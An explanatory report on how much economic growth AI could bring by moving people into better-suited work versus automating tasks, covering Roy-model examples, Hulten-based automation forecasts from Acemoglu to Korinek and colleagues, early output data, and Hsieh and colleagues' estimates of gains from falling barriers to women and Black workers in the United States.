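# AI and the allocation of talent: how much growth could come from moving people into better-suited work rather than from automating tasks

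## What does it mean to raise output by reallocating talent rather than automating tasks?

The allocation of talent is which people do which jobs, at which firms and with which training. A country can become richer by improving this allocation, even if nobody invents anything new. Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise output this way as well as by replacing labour with machines. When an AI system does a task more cheaply than a person, the extra output is an automation gain. When AI helps people move into jobs where they produce more, the extra output from these moves, with technology held fixed, is a reallocation gain. Forecasters have mostly studied automation. According to OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), most discussions of AI and employment begin with the question of which jobs AI can perform.

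### Output, productivity and misallocation

Output per person is a country's total production, usually its gross domestic product (GDP), divided by its population. It rises when a larger share of people work, when they have more equipment or schooling, or when the same labour and capital produce more. The last of these is a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. In the usual notation, Y = A × F(K, H), where Y is output per worker, K is physical capital per worker, H is the worker's skill and schooling, and A is TFP.

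Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output that remains after economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital. Both new technology and a better arrangement of workers raise it. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, separated the two by writing TFP as the stock of ideas multiplied by an allocation term, which reaches its maximum of 1 when no rearrangement would add to output. In his rough accounts for the United States since the 1950s, GDP per person grew by about 2 per cent a year, with TFP contributing 1.3 percentage points. He credited 1.0 point to ideas and 0.3 to better allocation, and he warned that the 0.3 is very uncertain.

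Misallocation is an arrangement of people or resources that yields less output than another feasible arrangement of them would. Restuccia and Rogerson (2017), in *The Causes and Costs of Misallocation*, explain the idea with an economy in which many producers of the same good differ in productivity and share a fixed amount of labour and capital. If an extra worker would add more output at firm X than at firm Y, moving a worker from Y to X raises total output. Total output is largest when an extra worker would add the same amount at every firm.

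The word "feasible" matters because moving people has costs. If retraining a teacher as a programmer costs more than the change of job would add to output, keeping her in the classroom wastes nothing. These costs also make waste harder to measure. When workers add more output at some firms than at others, the gap may be a sign of waste, but Restuccia and Rogerson point out that it may also reflect the cost of moving people or errors in the firms' records.

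### A two-person example

A hypothetical town has two workers, Ana and Ben, and two jobs, one in programming and one in teaching. The table gives the value of what each worker would produce in each job.

| | As a programmer | As a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | 8 | 7 |

The town produces 17 units of output when Ana programs and Ben teaches, but only 14 when Ana teaches and Ben programs. Switching from the second arrangement to the first raises output by 3 units, or 21 per cent, without anyone working longer or buying a machine.

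The better arrangement relies on comparative advantage, which means being relatively better at one job than another, compared with other people. It can apply even when one person is better at both jobs. If Ana could produce 8 as a teacher, she would outperform Ben in both jobs, but the town would still produce 17 with her in the other job and only 16 with her teaching.

Automation could also bring the town's output to 17 from the worse starting point, if Ana stayed in the classroom and a machine took over the programming and produced 11 after covering its own cost. Ben would lose his job, however, and the 17 doesn't include anything he might produce next.

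Economists often start from the Roy model, in which each person has a different ability in each occupation and picks the occupation with the highest return. Ana would then pick programming unless there were a gap, which economists call a wedge, between what she produces and what she receives. If employers pay women half of what their programming is worth, Ana earns 5 as a programmer and 6 as a teacher, so she teaches. Extra training costs have the same effect. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, who graduated third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952 and could only get a job as a legal secretary.

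Ana may also teach because of search friction, which is the time, cost and missing information that keep workers and employers from finding each other. Perhaps she never heard of the programming job, or the employer had no way to judge her. Or she may prefer teaching. In that case the town gives up 3 units of measured output without anyone having made a mistake, so an output gain from reallocation may not be a gain in welfare.

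The values in the table hold only at particular prices, and prices change when people move. Without the rule of one post each, those values imply that the town would produce most, 18, with both people programming. But then the town would have no teacher, parents would bid up the price of lessons, and Ben's teaching would be worth more than 7. How far prices change depends on the elasticity of substitution, meaning how easily one kind of work replaces another. A general equilibrium analysis lets prices, wages and everyone else's choices adjust.

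Counting only what newcomers gain leaves out the effect on other workers, which can be large. Hsieh and colleagues estimate that falling barriers to women and Black men in the United States between 1960 and 2010 left white men's wages 11 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, because many white men shifted into lower-paid occupations.

### How AI could move people into better-suited work

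AI could reallocate talent by four routes: better information about workers and jobs, cheaper search, cheaper training, and lower skill requirements.

Information is the most direct of them. An employer who knew how well Ana programs would hire her, and Ana would apply if she knew it herself. The same person may do well at one firm and badly at another, so a single ranking of workers would not supply this knowledge. *Human Capital in Context* (2026) therefore treats a worker's quality as depending on both the worker and the firm. Its method turns each worker's career into a list of numbers, with similar workers getting similar lists. Algorithmic matching raised refugees' employment in an experiment reported in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026). Refugees probably know less than most job-seekers about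 the labour market they are entering, so the result may not carry over to a native-born accountant. Higher employment is also different from a better fit among people who already have jobs.

Easier job search helps people act on what they know. In October 2026 California launched a tool that reads a résumé and suggests matching state job classifications. According to *Newsom Launches AI Tool to Match Californians' Skills With State Jobs* (2026), the tool had drawn about 21,500 clicks since a soft launch, which shows interest but not hires. Online job boards give reason for caution. Equitable Growth's *How job-matching technologies can build a fairer and more efficient U.S. labor...* (2018) recounts that the boards made vacancies easier to find but also multiplied the applications per opening. Unemployment spiked twice in the two decades after the internet spread, though it should have fallen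 if search friction were its main cause. Recessions explain much of that, so the episode is weak evidence against easier search. But it shows that making search easier for each applicant need not make it easier for the market as a whole.

Cheaper training can make it worthwhile to move people into different work. In the example, the swap adds 3, so if Ana needs a programming course that costs 5, the town is right to leave her in the classroom. If an AI tutor cuts the cost to 2, the swap becomes worthwhile, and leaving her there becomes a misallocation. Equitable Growth also describes platforms on which job-seekers practise a skill and earn a credential to show employers. These platforms combine training with information about workers' skills.

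AI could also make the job itself less demanding. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification. They distinguish it from automation, in which capital replaces labour in a task, and from augmentation, in which the worker becomes more productive at the task. In their model, simplification lets lower-skill workers compete for jobs that had been closed to them, and it is the main reason AI narrows wage inequality across the scenarios they examine.

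Reallocation gains are harder to define when technology is also changing. Suppose Ana is teaching and Ben is programming, and a new tool would raise Ben's output as a teacher from 7 to 9. Until they swap jobs, the tool adds nothing and the town still makes 14. After the swap, it makes 19. The swap alone would have added 3 of the extra 5, and the other 2 required both the swap and the tool, so a forecaster would be wrong to credit all 5 to either one.

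Automation also moves people, but for a different reason. In the forecasting model of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI displaces workers from cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), and some of them must find work elsewhere. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade, with a range from 6 million to 16 million, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining.

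When automation displaces workers, their moves to new jobs are not reallocation gains in the sense used here. A claims clerk who becomes a care worker after software takes over the claims may be worse suited to the new job than to the old one. Her move determines how much of the automation gain the economy keeps. If she spends a year unemployed, or ends up in work that uses none of her skills, part of the saving from the software is lost. Counting her new wage as a reallocation gain on top of the full automation gain would count the same output twice.

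### Level effects and growth effects

Moving people into better-suited work raises output once. Once Ana programs and Ben teaches, the town stays 21 per cent richer than it was, but the change does not keep making it richer. Economists call this one-time rise a level effect, as distinct from a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the rate at which output grows.

A level effect raises growth only while it is arriving, and the faster it arrives, the more it adds each year. Hsieh and colleagues calculate that removing the barriers that women and Black men still faced in 2010 would raise output in the United States by 9.9 per cent. If that gain arrived evenly over ten years, annual growth would be about 0.95 percentage points higher (1.099^(1/10) − 1). If it arrived over thirty years, growth would be about 0.3 points higher (1.099^(1/30) − 1). In both cases, the extra growth would then stop.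 A permanent increase of 0.3 points in the growth rate would also make output about 10 per cent higher after thirty years, but after sixty it would be about 21 per cent higher, and the gap would keep widening.

Economists have disagreed about how much the distinction between a one-off gain and permanently faster growth matters in practice. The commentator Noah Smith accused John Cochrane, an advocate of free-market reform, of presenting one-off improvements in efficiency as if they would raise growth for good. Cochrane (2015), in *smith meet jones*, answered with China, whose GDP per person rose from $955 in 2000 to $7,594 in 2014. He regards that rise as a pure level effect, the result of removing barriers to efficiency, yet most people would call it growth. China is good evidence that a one-off gain can raise growth for many years. It is weaker evidence of how large the gain could be elsewhere,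 because China began far behind countries whose methods it could copy, and Cochrane extrapolates from a line fitted across countries to argue that the United States has comparable room for improvement.

The gains from automation need not run out in the same way. When a firm hands a task to a machine at the moment the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, the switch saves almost nothing. According to Jones and Tonetti, the gain comes afterward, because the task then improves at the pace of machines, which in their historical data has been at least 3 percentage points a year faster than the pace of people. Moving Ana to a job that suits her doesn't bring this faster growth, unless her new job is to invent things. So even if the two gains were equal in 2030, the gain from automation could be much larger by 2060.

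### What depends on the answer

Forecasters seldom estimate how much growth AI could bring by moving people into better-suited work rather than by automating tasks, partly because of how they build their models. Korinek and colleagues sort workers into two groups of occupations and treat everyone within a group as alike, and a displaced worker who changes group earns the new group's wage at once. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, but it means their model cannot represent a gifted programmer stuck in sales. Hulten's theorem, which is often used to estimate the economy-wide effect of savings on particular tasks, likewise assumes an economy with no misallocation to begin with.

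The omission matters more if automation is slow. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises GDP in 2030 by 1.6, 8.3 or 32 per cent. A reallocation gain of even one or two percentage points would be a large part of AI's effect on the economy in the lowest scenario, but hard to detect in the highest.

Governments would also need different policies in the two cases. Much of the gain from reallocation depends on the rules and institutions that decide who may enter a job. Ramírez and colleagues report that roughly 85 per cent of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. A tool that finds someone a suitable job is of little use if a licence requirement keeps them out of it. With rapid automation, the more pressing matter is how people who lose work get an income, and the options Korinek and colleagues mention range from retraining to new forms of insurance and income support.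 Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues for targeted and adaptive measures over sweeping ones because the effects will be uneven. To target such measures well, a government would need to know whether workers have lost a job to a machine or have never reached the job that suits them.

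## How large are the gains that automation forecasts predict, and how are they calculated?

Forecasts of what automation will add to growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to more than ten points. The low forecasts, and many in the middle, calculate the gain with a single multiplication based on Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978.

### Hulten's theorem

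When some of an economy's tasks become cheaper, TFP rises by roughly their share of GDP times the average saving on them:

TFP gain ≈ GDP share of the affected tasks × average cost saving

If tasks worth 5 per cent of GDP become 10 per cent cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.5 per cent.

To see why this works, suppose insurers pay clerks $100 million a year to process claims, and software becomes able to do the same work for $73 million. If the clerks move to new work worth the $100 million they used to earn, the country gains $100 million of output, uses $73 million of it to run the software, and ends up $27 million richer. That equals the insurers' saving, so a forecaster can calculate the gain from the insurers' costs without finding out what the clerks did next.

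The shortcut fails when the clerks' new work is worth less than their old work. If it is worth $80 million, the insurers still save $27 million but the country gains only $7 million. If it is worth less than $73 million, automation makes the country poorer even though the insurers profit. So a forecast that uses Hulten's theorem already includes the value of displaced workers' new work in the gain, and values that work as highly as their old jobs. The theorem's assumption of no misallocation justifies this.

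The multiplication is also only an approximation, and it is most accurate for small changes. If AI made half of all tasks almost free, people would spend a different share of their income on them, so multiplying by today's GDP shares would estimate the gains poorly.

### The forecasts of 2023 to 2025

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first released in 2024, made the best-known calculation of this kind. He took tasks worth 20 per cent of GDP to be exposed to AI, so that AI could do them or speed them up, and assumed that using AI would pay for itself within ten years in 23 per cent of these. That leaves tasks worth 4.6 per cent of GDP. He expected labour costs on those tasks to fall by 27 per cent, and since labour makes up 53.5 per cent of their cost, their total cost falls by 14.4 per cent. The TFP gain is 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent over ten years, which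 is about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu's evidence covers AI from 2023 and earlier. The 23 per cent comes from a study of when computer vision would become cheaper than staff, and the 27 per cent is the average from two experiments with early language-model tools, one in office writing and one in customer support. Because those experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, he regarded 0.66 per cent as an upper limit and thought a gain of a little over half a per cent more likely.

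His inputs limit how large the gain can be. If AI cost nothing, the same 4.6 per cent of tasks would raise TFP by about 2.5 per cent. If AI did every task and saved his 14.4 per cent on each, the one-time rise in TFP would be 14.4 per cent. A much larger gain would require AI both to do a large share of tasks and to save a lot on each.

Goldman Sachs had published a far higher estimate in 2023. Its economists thought that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7 per cent and add about 1.5 points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States, over a decade that begins only once firms have adopted AI widely. They judged that AI could do about 18 per cent of the world's work, but unlike Acemoglu, they did not estimate how much of that work would be profitable to automate. At his cost saving of 14.4 per cent, the wider coverage would still produce a gain of only 2.6 per cent. The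 rest of the 7 per cent has to come from larger gains per worker and from what displaced workers produce in new jobs. Goldman's economists assumed that about 7 per cent of American workers would lose their jobs entirely and that most of them would find new ones that were only slightly less productive.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) kept Acemoglu's formula and changed the inputs, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists side by side. Raising the exposed share of GDP from 20 to 60 per cent increases the ten-year gain from 0.66 to 2.0 per cent. If AI is also profitable to use in 50 per cent of the exposed tasks rather than 23, the gain is 4.3 per cent. Raising the labour cost saving to 40 per cent then brings it to 6.4 per cent, and a slightly higher labour share brings it to 6.8 per cent, or 0.68 points a year. Exposure accounts for the largest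 part of this tenfold difference. It is also hard to measure, since researchers usually estimate it by having people or language models judge lists of tasks. When Aghion and Bunel tried lower and higher values from the literature, their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

At the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief (2024) estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years. They used a model of many industries that buy from one another, which accounts for a drag on growth that a single multiplication misses. If AI helps some industries much more than others, their products get cheaper, and a growing share of spending and employment moves to the industries that AI helps least. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects a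 total gain of 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 3 per cent by 2055, according to Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026). That compilation, made for investors, is only a rough guide, since it lists Aghion and Bunel at 0.2 to 0.4 points a year, well below the 0.68 in MIT's table.

### The forecasts of 2026

Korinek and colleagues wrote the most detailed forecast of 2026 for a research institute at the AI company Anthropic. It gives three scenarios for 2030. They simulate a full model, but a version of the same multiplication comes close to their results.

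| Forecast | Exposed tasks (share of GDP) | Share of these where firms use AI | Saving on labour cost | Labour share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 (log) | 60% | 0.7% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 (log) | 60% | 3.1% in six years |
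| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 (log) | 60% | 13.4% in six years |

The savings in logarithms correspond to ordinary cost cuts of 26, 36 and 55 per cent. The modest scenario is therefore close to Acemoglu's forecast, except that the gain arrives in six years instead of ten. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 per cent of all tasks and cuts their cost by more than half.

GDP rises by more than TFP in all three scenarios. In the extreme one, GDP rises by 32 per cent and TFP by 13.4 per cent. The difference comes from extra machines and data centres rather than extra employment, since unemployment in that scenario reaches nearly 12 per cent, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In the substantial scenario, unemployment is 4.6 per cent. Unlike the forecasts that simply apply Hulten's theorem, this one subtracts something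 for workers who have lost a job and not yet found another. Its treatment of those who do find one is still optimistic, because they earn their new group's full wage at once.

Acemoglu's estimate has hardly changed. In June 2026 he still expected a TFP gain of roughly 0.55 per cent over a decade, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. Aghion's estimate has risen. He told a conference in September that AI could add about 1.08 points a year to productivity growth for ten years and might have a larger effect than the IT revolution, as reported in Sina's *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点* (2026). He may not have changed his mind, though, because 1.08 falls within the range of 0.8 to 1.3 points that he and Bunel calculated in 2024 by a separate method, which compared AI with the spread of electricity and computers.

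Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, has said that AI's boost to American growth is nearing its peak (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). This is compatible with the bank's 7 per cent forecast, because he was describing the near term and the forecast covers the decade after widespread adoption.

### Models in which AI can do nearly all work

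Multiplying the affected share of GDP by the cost saving gives only a one-time rise in the level of output. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare inventions that have only this effect to the light bulb. They argue that generative AI also resembles the electric dynamo, which led to decades of further inventions, and the microscope, which made research itself more productive. If they are right, a calculation based on Hulten's theorem misses a good part of the effect. Economists who want to include that part, or to study full automation, need a model of the whole economy.

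Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built an influential one. They treat tasks as complements, so that plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Output is

Y = A × [β^(1−ρ) × K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where β is the share of tasks that machines do, K is capital, L is labour, and ρ is a negative number that is further below zero the harder it is to replace one task with another.

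Suppose ρ is −1, so the elasticity of substitution is one half, and people initially do every task and produce 1 unit of output. Machines then take over half of the tasks and do them in unlimited amounts at no cost. Output rises to 4 if the displaced workers all move into the remaining tasks, but only to 2 if they stop working. It can't rise further in either case, however good the machines become at their tasks, because the economy still needs the tasks that people do. Aghion and colleagues call these tasks weak links. A forecast can also depend heavily on re-employment, which accounts for 2 of the 4 units of output in this example.

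In this model, growth from automation continues as long as machines take over new tasks. If they take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows at a steady rate, even as the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero. Jones and Tonetti have built weak links into a projection for the United States that also lets machines do research. Growth accelerates slowly in their projection, and in one draft output was only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher by 2060.

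Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, gets much faster growth by removing the weak links. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with computers, given enough computing power. He divides work into bottlenecks, such as producing energy and food, without which the economy can't keep growing, and supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, which it could do without. Eventually computers do all of the bottleneck work. If every task is a bottleneck, output becomes

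Y = A × (computing power + the computing power it would take to replace all human workers)

In Restrepo's model, computers need people to be useful before AGI, and the contributions of the two multiply. After AGI their contributions add, so output grows as fast as computing power. Restrepo cites an increase in the world's computing capacity from about 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second between 1980 and 2007, or 29 per cent a year. If computing power kept growing at that pace, the economy in his model would eventually grow by 29 per cent a year too, and faster if computers also did the science. He does not say when this would happen.

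Restrepo explains why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people some essential work of their own, even though it does for a small country that trades with a large one. If computers did some of the bottleneck tasks and people did the rest, the computers' output would keep growing while the people's stayed fixed, and the loss from this imbalance would grow every year. Eventually it would become worthwhile to use computers for the human tasks as well.

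Restrepo's model assumes that every person and computer is always employed where it adds the most, which rules out any gain from reallocation. Workers do change tasks, within the limits of their skills. If scarce computing power limits automation, they leave a task gradually as computers take it over, but if the limit is inventing the software, a task can be automated all at once, with sudden losses for the people who did it. When computers can do the last task that a worker's skills allow, the worker's wage falls to the cost of the computing power that would do the same work, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

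Acemoglu and Restrepo answer different questions. Acemoglu assumes a small set of tasks, a fixed saving and a period of ten years. Restrepo assumes that computers can do everything and that their number grows without limit, with no set time period. A forecast for the next decade needs an estimate of how quickly an economy could move from the first situation to the second.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think such growth is a long way off, although they accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. They consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline, which would make a country about twice as rich in 15 years. They argue that double-digit growth requires several conditions to hold at once. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy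 while people keep spending heavily on the goods it makes cheap. Firms would have to invest in the extra output and find buyers for it, AI would have to speed up research enormously, and AI-driven cyberattacks would have to do no great damage. Moll and Imas have bet that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5 per cent a year. The experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

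### What output data show so far

Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, report the largest effect on actual output. They used administrative records covering essentially all US employers to compare industries and states whose occupations are more exposed to AI with less exposed ones, before and after AI tools for businesses came onto the market in 2021. They attributed any extra change in the more exposed group to AI, a method called difference-in-differences. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, output rose by 7 per cent. Employment rose by 4 per cent where AI probably needs a human collaborator, and did not change significantly where AI can do tasks alone.

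An effect of 7 per cent is ten times Acemoglu's forecast for a decade, but the numbers are not comparable, because the 7 per cent is how much better the exposed places did than the others, and some of that gain may be business the others lost. The effect also begins in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and while the pandemic was changing what people bought and where they worked, so some of it may not be due to AI. Johnston and Makridis allow for shocks that hit a whole state or a whole industry in a given year, which removes much of this problem, but not for shocks to one industry in particular states.

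National productivity figures are harder to interpret. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, cites the economist Jason Furman's finding that American labour productivity grew by 2.8 per cent in a year and now stands 2.2 per cent above the Congressional Budget Office's pre-pandemic forecast. Furman and Imas both see signs of AI in these numbers. So does Erik Brynjolfsson, who, according to Fortune (2026), pointed out that the economy kept growing in 2025 although revised data cut that year's job gains from 584,000 to 181,000. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a San Francisco Federal Reserve measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder in good times. On that measure, labour productivity rose by 0.2 per cent in a year.

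The gap between the figures of 2.8 and 0.2 per cent, for roughly the same period, is several times larger than the boost Aghion and Bunel expected from AI. Data this noisy can't show which of the smaller forecasts is right, although they would probably show growth on the scale of the extreme scenario. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June, judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. They add that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

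Salomé Baslandze and colleagues, whose work Imas summarises, surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and calculated that AI raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8 per cent in finance and high-skill services and about 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives expected the effect to roughly double in 2026. The gains they perceived were much larger than those visible in their firms' revenues, which may mean that the revenue comes later or that the executives were too optimistic.

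In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of AI use to the official records of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out any larger than 2 per cent. But people who used AI were more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster, though there were too few of them to affect the average. AI may have helped them into better-paid work, or ambitious people may be quicker both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

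## How much did the United States gain when barriers to women and Black workers fell, and how much is left?

The best-known estimate of how much output a country gained by reallocating talent comes from a 2019 paper by Hsieh and colleagues, which covers the United States between 1960 and 2010. The share of American doctors and lawyers who were white men fell from 94 per cent in 1960 to 62 per cent in 2010. A 2012 draft of the paper gives a similar fall for managers, from 86 per cent in 1960 to 57 per cent in 2008. The distribution of talent for medicine or law can hardly have changed that much in fifty years, so many women and Black men who would have made good doctors in 1960 were probably doing something else.

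They used census data on Black and white men and women aged 25 to 54, sorting them into 66 paid occupations plus work at home.

### A Roy model with two barriers

In this version of the Roy model, people choose an occupation and an amount of training before they start work. Two wedges distort these choices. One is pay discrimination, where an employer pays a woman lawyer only a fraction 1 − τw of what her work is worth. The other is a barrier to training, where she pays 1 + τh for legal training that costs a white man 1. Both wedges vary by occupation and group, and the model sets them to zero for white men.

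The two wedges combine into a single barrier for each group in each occupation:

τ = (1 + τh)^η ÷ (1 − τw)

Here η, about 0.1, measures how much skill people gain by spending more on training. A τ of 1 means no barrier, and a τ of 2 makes an occupation as unattractive as halving its pay would. In their *Supplement to "The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth"* (2019), Hsieh and colleagues describe the training wedge as shorthand for discrimination in university admissions, unequal funding of schools for Black and white children, and parents who do more to develop their sons' math skills than their daughters'.

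The share of a group that chooses occupation i is then

share = r_i^θ ÷ (r_1^θ + r_2^θ + … + r_67^θ)

where r_i is the reward that a member of the group with average talent would get from occupation i. It depends on the occupation's pay for skill, the schooling it needs and how much the group likes the work, all divided by τ. The exponent θ is higher when people's talents vary less from one occupation to another. In that case a small barrier is enough to divert many people. The main results use θ = 2.

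Suppose law and teaching are the only occupations and each offers a reward of 1. Half of men choose each occupation. If women face a τ of 2 in law because of pay discrimination, their reward there falls to 0.5, and the share who become lawyers is 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 1²), or 20 per cent. Because some of the women who teach would have produced more as lawyers, women's average output is about 5 per cent lower than men's, if training plays no part and prices stay fixed.

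### Working out the barriers from wages and jobs

In this model, discrimination against women lawyers doesn't make women's pay unusually low in law, because only women with a great talent for law still choose it, and their talent makes up for the lower pay per unit of skill. In the example, women earn 21 per cent less than men in both jobs, although only the law firms discriminate. The pay gap in an occupation is therefore a poor guide to the size of the barrier there.

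Hsieh and colleagues rely mainly on which jobs people hold. Rearranging the equations of the model gives

τ = (group's share ÷ white men's share)^(−1/θ) × (group's wage ÷ white men's wage)^(−(1−η))

For the women lawyers in the example, the shares are 20 and 50 per cent and the relative wage is 0.79. With η at zero, the formula gives a τ of 0.4^(−1/2) × 0.79^(−1), which is 2. For the women teachers, τ is 1. Applied to the census data, the formula gives a τ of about 10 for white women in law and medicine in 1960 and below 2 in 2010. Across all occupations, average τ fell from about 7 to 3 for white women, from 8 to 3 for Black women and from 3 to 1.5 for Black men.

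The paper attributes little of the growth to changing preferences. If women had avoided law because they disliked it, the model implies that law firms would have had to pay them relatively well to attract them, as with any unpleasant job. Census data show no sign of this. In 1980 young white women were 64 times as likely as young white men to be secretaries and a quarter as likely to be lawyers, yet the gap between their pay and men's was almost the same in the two jobs. The argument assumes that people choose jobs mainly by talent, and the estimated gain shrinks if many choose by taste.

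Pay discrimination and barriers to training can be told apart by when they affect workers. Poor schooling stays with a generation for life, whereas pay discrimination affects workers of all ages in the same year. Census data can be used to follow women who were 25 to 34 in 1960 as they reached 35 to 44 in 1970 and 45 to 54 in 1980. These women catch up with men during their careers if employers discriminate less, while better access to university lets the next generation start out closer to men. So if women earned 60 per cent of men's pay at 30 and 66 per cent at 40, the calculation would attribute the improvement to a 10 per cent rise in 1 − τw, the share of pay left after discrimination.

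Each generation of white women started out much closer to men than the one before, but then caught up at about the same pace. For Black men the data show both patterns, especially from the 1960s to the 1980s. The data don't show how the total barrier was divided in 1960, so Hsieh and colleagues assume it was split evenly between pay and training.

### What falling barriers added

To measure the gain, they simulated the same fifty years with the barriers held at their starting level, while technology, schooling, preferences and the population changed as they did in reality. The table shows how much of the growth disappears when the barriers don't fall.

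| Share of growth, 1960–2010, due to | Both barriers falling | Training barriers only | Pay discrimination only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market GDP per person | 41.5% | 36.0% | 7.7% |
| Market GDP per worker | 24.0% | 40.0% | −9.8% |
| Market earnings per person | 38.4% | 18.9% | 26.0% |
| Participation in paid work | 90.4% | 24.9% | 56.2% |
| GDP per person including work at home | 32.7% | 30.6% | 4.4% |

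The 41.5 per cent is much larger than the 24 per cent because many women entered paid work. Participation rose from 60 to 76 per cent of adults in these age groups, and falling barriers account for nine-tenths of the rise. Someone who leaves unpaid work at home for a job adds her whole output to market GDP, although the country loses what she did at home. Including home production reduces the contribution of falling barriers to about a third of growth. The 2013 working paper by Hsieh and colleagues estimated that contribution at 15 to 20 per cent of growth in output per worker, and the later estimate for the same measure is 24 per cent.

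Real earnings per person in the sample grew by 1.8 per cent a year, and falling barriers account for 38.4 per cent of that growth, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. Over fifty years, this compounds to earnings roughly 40 per cent higher than they would have been with the barriers of 1960. The 0.7 points are more than twice the 0.3 points that Jones credited to better allocation in his growth accounts, partly because Jones was breaking down TFP, which leaves out extra workers and extra training.

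Falling training barriers account for far more of the growth in output than falling pay discrimination does, but pay discrimination accounts for more of the growth in earnings. An employer who stops underpaying a woman raises her earnings at once, even if she produces no more than before. Falling pay discrimination on its own would have slowed growth in output per worker, because it drew in people with modest talent for paid work. The separate effects of removing each barrier mostly add up to more than the effect of removing both, because removing either one already moves the people who were most badly placed.

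White women account for 33.8 of the 41.5 per cent, Black women for 3.7 and Black men for 1.2, mainly because there are many more white women. But falling barriers account for about half of the growth in Black women's earnings and 29 per cent of the growth in Black men's. Most of the gains in output came between 1970 and 2000, and without them productivity growth in the 1970s would have been close to zero.

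### How believable the estimate is

The estimate depends most on the assumption that the talents of women and Black men relative to white men did not change. If women had become more gifted at law after 1960, the model would count it as a falling barrier. Test scores offer some support for this assumption. On a national aptitude test, young white women averaged 53.6 and young white men 54.3 in 1979, while in 1997 the women averaged 57.4 and the men 55.5. However, the scores are weak evidence of talent for a particular profession.

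Two rough checks in the paper give very different results. If the earnings of women and Black men had stayed at their 1960 level relative to white men's, earnings per person would have grown only 63 per cent as much, which implies that the narrowing of these gaps contributed 37 per cent of the growth. That is close to the model's 38.4 per cent, but Hsieh and colleagues consider the match a coincidence because the calculation ignores factors such as the effect on white men's pay. The second check uses only the average and spread of the barriers, and attributes about 12 per cent of growth in total output to them, against 33 per cent in the full model. It assumes that the barriers follow a log-normal distribution, which Hsieh and colleagues regard as unreasonable. Even so, the gap between 12 and 33 per cent shows how much the estimate depends on which occupations had the high barriers.

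Outside evidence supports parts of the model. The supplement compares the estimated barriers for Black men in 37 states with white residents' answers to survey questions on racial issues such as interracial marriage and segregated schools. The survey answers account for about 60 per cent of the variation between states, even though they were not used to estimate the barriers.

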